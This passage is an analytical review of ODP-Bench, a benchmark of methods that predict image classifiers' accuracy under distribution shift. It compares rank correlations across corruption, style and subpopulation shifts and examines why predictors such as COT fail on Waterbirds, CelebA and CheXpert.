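ODP-Bench found that current predictors do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. The table shows some of the results.

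| Dataset | What changes | Highest ρ | Predictors above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 0.991 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.970 | 9 |
| ObjectNet | Viewpoint and setting | 0.973 | 5 |
| ImageNet-C | Corruption | 0.933 | 4 |
| ImageNet sketches | Style | 0.987 | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Corruption | 0.839 | 2 |
| iWildCam | Camera | 0.669 | 0 |
| CelebA | Hair colour and sex | 0.602 | 0 |

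On average, six of the ten predictors are above 0.7 on the four corrupted datasets, compared with about three on the other 25. These averages support the headline claim, but results vary widely within both groups. Nine predictors are above 0.7 on NICO++, which changes the background behind 60 kinds of object, while only two are on TinyImageNet-C, one of the corrupted datasets.

It is fairer to compare datasets that share the same networks, and the results for the 57 CIFAR-10 networks support the headline finding. Nine predictors score above 0.7 on the corrupted images, but only four do on each of CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and STL-10. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 would still leave nine on the corrupted images, but only two on each of CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10 and STL-10.

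The 109 ImageNet networks are about as easy to rank under a change of style as under heavy corruption. Four predictors have a ρ above 0.7 on ImageNet-C, five on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, and four on both sketches and renditions, which include cartoons. Yu and colleagues single out ATC, neighbourhood invariance, agreement and COTT as the best predictors overall. The average ρ of these four is 0.87 on ImageNet-C, 0.91 on sketches and 0.85 on renditions.

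One reason is that the two corruption tests differ in difficulty. CIFAR-10-C includes all five strengths of each corruption, but Yu and colleagues used only the strongest for ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C to save computation. *SwordBench* left out this level as too damaging. In a separate test, neighbourhood invariance ranked networks less well as corruption grew stronger. The complete ImageNet-C would therefore probably have been easier, and the headline result might have held for ImageNet too.

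The type of shift is also a poor guide to difficulty. The benchmark lists ObjectNet and two wildlife collections, iWildCam and TerraInc, as changes of camera location. Five predictors score above 0.7 on ObjectNet, but none does on either wildlife collection. Among changes of style, five predictors score above 0.7 on PACS and five on OfficeHome, a collection of everyday objects in four styles, but only two do on DomainNet. Yu and colleagues attribute this decline to more complex and varied styles. However, the number of classes also rises, from 7 in PACS to 65 in OfficeHome and 345 in DomainNet, so the styles may not be the cause.

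NICO++ may be easy for the predictors because changing the background alters the images but hardly alters the relation between images and labels. A separate study measured that relation as more stable in NICO++ than in similar collections. The explanation fits the theory, since most predictors need that relation to stay fixed, but one dataset cannot confirm it.

### How much comes from source accuracy

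ATC and COTT set a threshold so that their estimate matches each network's accuracy on source data. COT and the nuclear norm do not use source accuracy. The difference matters a great deal when ranking networks:

| Target set | ATC | COTT | COT | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.357 | 0.260 |
| ImageNet sketches | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.582 | 0.500 |
| ImageNet renditions | 0.742 | 0.885 | 0.404 | 0.325 |
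| Satellite images | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.681 | 0.716 |

The comparison of COT with COTT is especially clear because both match predictions to the source class frequencies. The threshold corrects for some networks being more overconfident than others. Because ATC and COTT set their thresholds on the source data, both would rank the networks perfectly on that data. They should keep most of that ranking if the target resembles the source, as ImageNetV2 does.

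Under accuracy-on-the-line, ranking networks by source accuracy would work well without using any target images. ODP-Bench does not include source accuracy among its ten predictors, so its results do not show how much using the target images improves the ranking.

A later comparison suggests that they may add little. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) ranked 48 networks on three of the same collections. Source accuracy, which doesn't use the unlabelled target images, ranked the networks slightly better than either ATC or ALine-D. Its ρ was 0.73 on PACS, 0.68 on OfficeHome and 0.62 on DomainNet, compared with 0.58, 0.53 and 0.47 for ATC and 0.72, 0.67 and 0.60 for ALine-D.

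The results for the nuclear norm also conflict with those of Deng and colleagues, who found an average ρ of 0.935 on six variants of ImageNet. In ODP-Bench, its ρ ranges from 0.135 to 0.712 on the ImageNet variants that use the Torchvision networks. The model pools may explain the conflict, because the nuclear norm uses uncorrected confidence and the networks in ODP-Bench may differ more in how overconfident they are.

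### Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert

The predictors did worst on the three datasets for subpopulation shift. In each, a cue that usually goes with one label in the training data is misleading in the target:

- Waterbirds asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water, but the target set shows them on land.
- CelebA asks whether a person is blond. The target set consists of blond men, who make up 1% of the data according to *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on training networks to cope with such shifts.
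- CheXpert asks whether a chest X-ray shows illness. The target set consists of women who are ill, and the misleading cues are sex and race.

Only DoC exceeds 0.7 on Waterbirds, and only the dispersion score does on CheXpert. No predictor does on CelebA. Yu and colleagues suggest that the networks are confidently wrong because they rely on the cue. Suppose one network predicts hair color mostly from sex. It labels 80 of 100 blond men "not blond", and its mean confidence is 0.95. Another relies on the hair itself, labels 60 of the men correctly and has a mean confidence of 0.70. Ranking by mean confidence would put the first network ahead, even though it labels only 20 of the men correctly.

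Scores that do not use confidence can fail for the same reason. On CelebA, ρ is 0.162 for agreement and 0.027 for neighbourhood invariance.

ATC's ρ is 0.219 on Waterbirds, 0.392 on CelebA and 0.052 on CheXpert. The low correlations suggest that these networks did not have the balance of mistakes that Garg and colleagues' proof requires.

#### Why COT reverses the order

COT has a ρ of −0.960 on Waterbirds, −0.922 on CelebA and −0.786 on CheXpert, so it ranks the networks almost backwards. The class frequencies are probably the cause, because all the images within each target set have the same correct label.

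According to *Mind the GAP*, 15% of CelebA's training examples are blond. If the validation data have the same share, COT requires 15% of the target labels to be "blond". Suppose for simplicity that a network is certain of every prediction. COT's estimate is then

estimated accuracy = 1 − |share predicted "blond" − 0.15|

Since all the men are blond, the share the network labels "blond" is its true accuracy. A network with 40% accuracy gets an estimate of 75%, while one with 80% accuracy gets 35%. Once accuracy is above 15%, each extra point lowers the estimate by one point. COTT uses the same class frequencies and also has strongly negative correlations, from −0.825 to −0.883.

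Yu and colleagues acknowledge that COT and COTT assume class frequencies change little, and that testing them on these datasets may be unfair. A ρ of −0.96 is therefore evidence that this assumption was broken, and we can infer little from it about how COT performs when cues are misleading.

#### The check on single categories of PACS

A target set with only one class could make the other predictors less reliable too. If every patient in a set is ill, a network that calls everyone ill is 100% accurate. To separate the effect of having one class from the effect of misleading cues, Yu and colleagues ranked the PACS networks on one category at a time, such as only the dogs, because these sets have a single class but no strong misleading cue.

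Five of the predictors do not need a variety of classes: ATC, DoC, neighbourhood invariance, MaNo and agreement. When the target contained only one of the seven PACS categories, their average ρ ranged from 0.637 to 0.786, depending on the category, compared with 0.718 for PACS as a whole. The same five average 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert. Having only one class in the target is therefore not enough to make these predictors fail.

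PACS is a reasonable choice for this check. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), a study of how accuracy in one subpopulation relates to accuracy in another, also groups PACS with the datasets that have rare subpopulations but no spurious correlation, and groups Waterbirds with those that have a spurious correlation. But PACS has seven classes instead of two, and its pictures and training data are different. A closer comparison would rank the CelebA networks on blond women alone. Like the set of blond men, that set would have only one class, but the cue would match the correct label. If the predictors worked on blond women and failed on blond men, the cue would almost certainly be responsible.

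#### Small and extreme target sets

Chance affects the results on these three datasets more than on the others. CelebA's target set has only 180 images. If exactly one of two networks is right on 10% of those images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is 2.4 points, which is enough to swap the ranks of many networks with similar accuracies.

The 30 networks are also less varied than their number suggests, because they are five runs each of six types. If the runs of each type were nearly identical, ρ would depend only on the order of the six types, and a useless score would have a ρ of about 0.83 or higher one time in 34. The three datasets provide 30 correlations, so one such value would be unsurprising. DoC's 0.825 on Waterbirds could therefore be luck, especially as its ρ on CheXpert is −0.752. Luck is much less likely to explain COT's results, because COT reverses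 the order on all three datasets, as its formula predicts.

The targets are also extreme, because each consists entirely of one group. A developer is more likely to see a milder change, such as blond men rising from 1% to 10% of the images. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (2023), a paper on choosing between models under this kind of shift, tests many mixtures of majority and minority groups as well as each group alone. ODP-Bench has no such mixtures, so it doesn't show how large the minority must be before the predictors fail.

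### The choice between ρ and R²

Five invented networks show how an outlier can inflate R², which is one reason why Yu and colleagues chose ρ:

| Network | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 0.80 |
| B | 83% | 0.82 |
| C | 82% | 0.81 |
| D | 81% | 0.83 |
| E | 30% | 0.20 |

R² is 0.99 because the score separates E from the rest, and one distant point is enough to determine the fitted line. But ρ is only 0.10 because the score ranks D first and A fourth.

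On the photographs in OfficeHome, where a few networks had accuracies below 40%, MaNo had an R² of 0.912 but a ρ of 0.475. On OfficeHome's product pictures, the dispersion score had a ρ of 0.793 but an R² of 0.475, because the points followed a curve instead of a line. In both cases, ρ was the better measure for choosing a network. R² is more relevant to a developer who wants to use a straight line to convert a score into an accuracy percentage.

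The PACS paintings are a less convincing example. Meta-distribution energy had a high R² and a ρ of −0.911 there, but the minus sign may only reflect how Yu and colleagues entered the score.

#### The sign of meta-distribution energy

Meta-distribution energy has a negative ρ on 23 of the 29 datasets. Yu and colleagues describe it as an average energy, and Peng and colleagues found that average energy rises as accuracy falls. The direction does not matter in Peng and colleagues' procedure, because a fitted regression converts the score into an accuracy. But in ODP-Bench, a score counts as a failure if it reliably rises as accuracy falls.

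COT is also a distance, so it should fall as accuracy rises, but its ρ is positive on 24 datasets. The benchmark apparently reverses COT's sign. The direction of energy scores is also confusing in the work of Deng and colleagues, who list average energy as rising with accuracy but explain that higher energy generally means lower confidence.

If the sign of meta-distribution energy were reversed, its ρ would be above 0.7 on five datasets, including CIFAR-10-C and NICO++, instead of none. The average ρ of the ten predictors on CIFAR-10-C would rise from 0.746 to 0.912. Their average would rise from 0.63 to 0.75 on the four corrupted datasets and from 0.36 to 0.42 on the other 25, so the gap between corruptions and other shifts would grow slightly. Meta-distribution energy would still be unreliable, because its correlation would be negative on six datasets.

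#### Finding the best networks

A team that needs one good network may not care how a score ranks the bad ones. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a leading network misclassified when the dataset's creators collected them, and most networks do poorly on it. MaNo ranks the whole pool badly on ImageNet-A, but nine of the 11 networks it places in the top tenth belong there, and ρ among those 11 is 0.927.

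On one NICO++ target, by contrast, ATC had a ρ of 0.952 over all the networks but only 0.455 among its top ten. Yu and colleagues recommend supplementing ρ with such measures but report them for only these two cases.

### Pretraining, architecture and training method

How well a predictor ranks networks can depend on how they were pretrained. On PACS, three predictors (ATC, neighbourhood invariance and COTT) ranked networks better after MoCo pretraining than after supervised pretraining, and better still after CLIP. MoCo learns from images alone, and CLIP does not train on class labels either. Yu and colleagues suggest that training without class labels makes networks less overconfident. Agreement, however, worked best after supervised pretraining.

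Most predictors were worse at ranking ViT-B/16 networks than ResNet-50 networks, although ATC was better. Yu and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of larger models is generally harder to predict. This comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion because it covers only two architectures, which differ in design as well as size.

Training the PACS networks with four methods meant to improve accuracy on new domains raised the average ρ of the ten predictors from 0.553 with ordinary training to between 0.569 and 0.620. Some individual scores changed much more. COT's ρ rose from 0.498 to 0.804 with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images. Agreement fell slightly with all four methods. The check on the Warehouse showed no such effect, but it covered only one training method and two scores.

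Lower calibration error does not always mean better ranking. Agreement ranked networks better on RxRx1, a collection of cell images, than on ImageNet renditions (0.979 against 0.926), even though CACE, the calibration error in Jiang and colleagues' theory, was much higher on RxRx1.

### Later results on other pools of networks

Newer papers have not settled how far these results depend on the networks in ODP-Bench. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested FRAP on their own networks in 2026 and measured errors in percentage points instead of ρ. Banerjee and colleagues also trained their own pool, but they used ρ and three of the same collections, so a rough comparison is possible:

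| Collection | ATC, ODP-Bench | ATC, 48 networks | Agreement, ODP-Bench | ALine-D, 48 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.708 | 0.58 | 0.909 | 0.72 |
| OfficeHome | 0.911 | 0.53 | 0.936 | 0.67 |
| DomainNet | 0.841 | 0.47 | 0.433 | 0.60 |

On DomainNet, ATC ranks models much better than agreement does in ODP-Bench, but worse in the newer test. The pool of 48 networks combines four architectures, including a simple fully connected network, with four training methods and three regularisation settings. The order of the predictors can therefore change with the networks tested, even when the images come from the same collection.

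Banerjee and colleagues propose a score that needs no target images. It extracts a network's circuits, the parts that produce its predictions for each class, and compares them across source domains. If *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the circuit for class *i* in one domain and the circuit for class *j* in another, the score is

average of *S*ᵢᵢ − average of *S*ᵢⱼ for *i* ≠ *j*

A network gets a high score if it recognises dogs the same way in photographs and paintings, and differently from horses. The score's ρ was 0.88 on PACS, 0.82 on OfficeHome and 0.79 on DomainNet, higher than that of ATC, ALine-D or source accuracy. These results come from the developers' own tests. The method needs several source domains, and with only one, ρ fell to between 0.39 and 0.52.

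On PACS, both predictors ranked networks almost as well on cartoons as on photographs. ATC's ρ was 0.65 when the target was photographs, 0.62 for cartoons, 0.54 for paintings and 0.51 for sketches. ALine-D's was 0.79, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.61 in the same order. On the Warehouse, however, cartoons more than doubled ATC's error in estimating a single network's accuracy.
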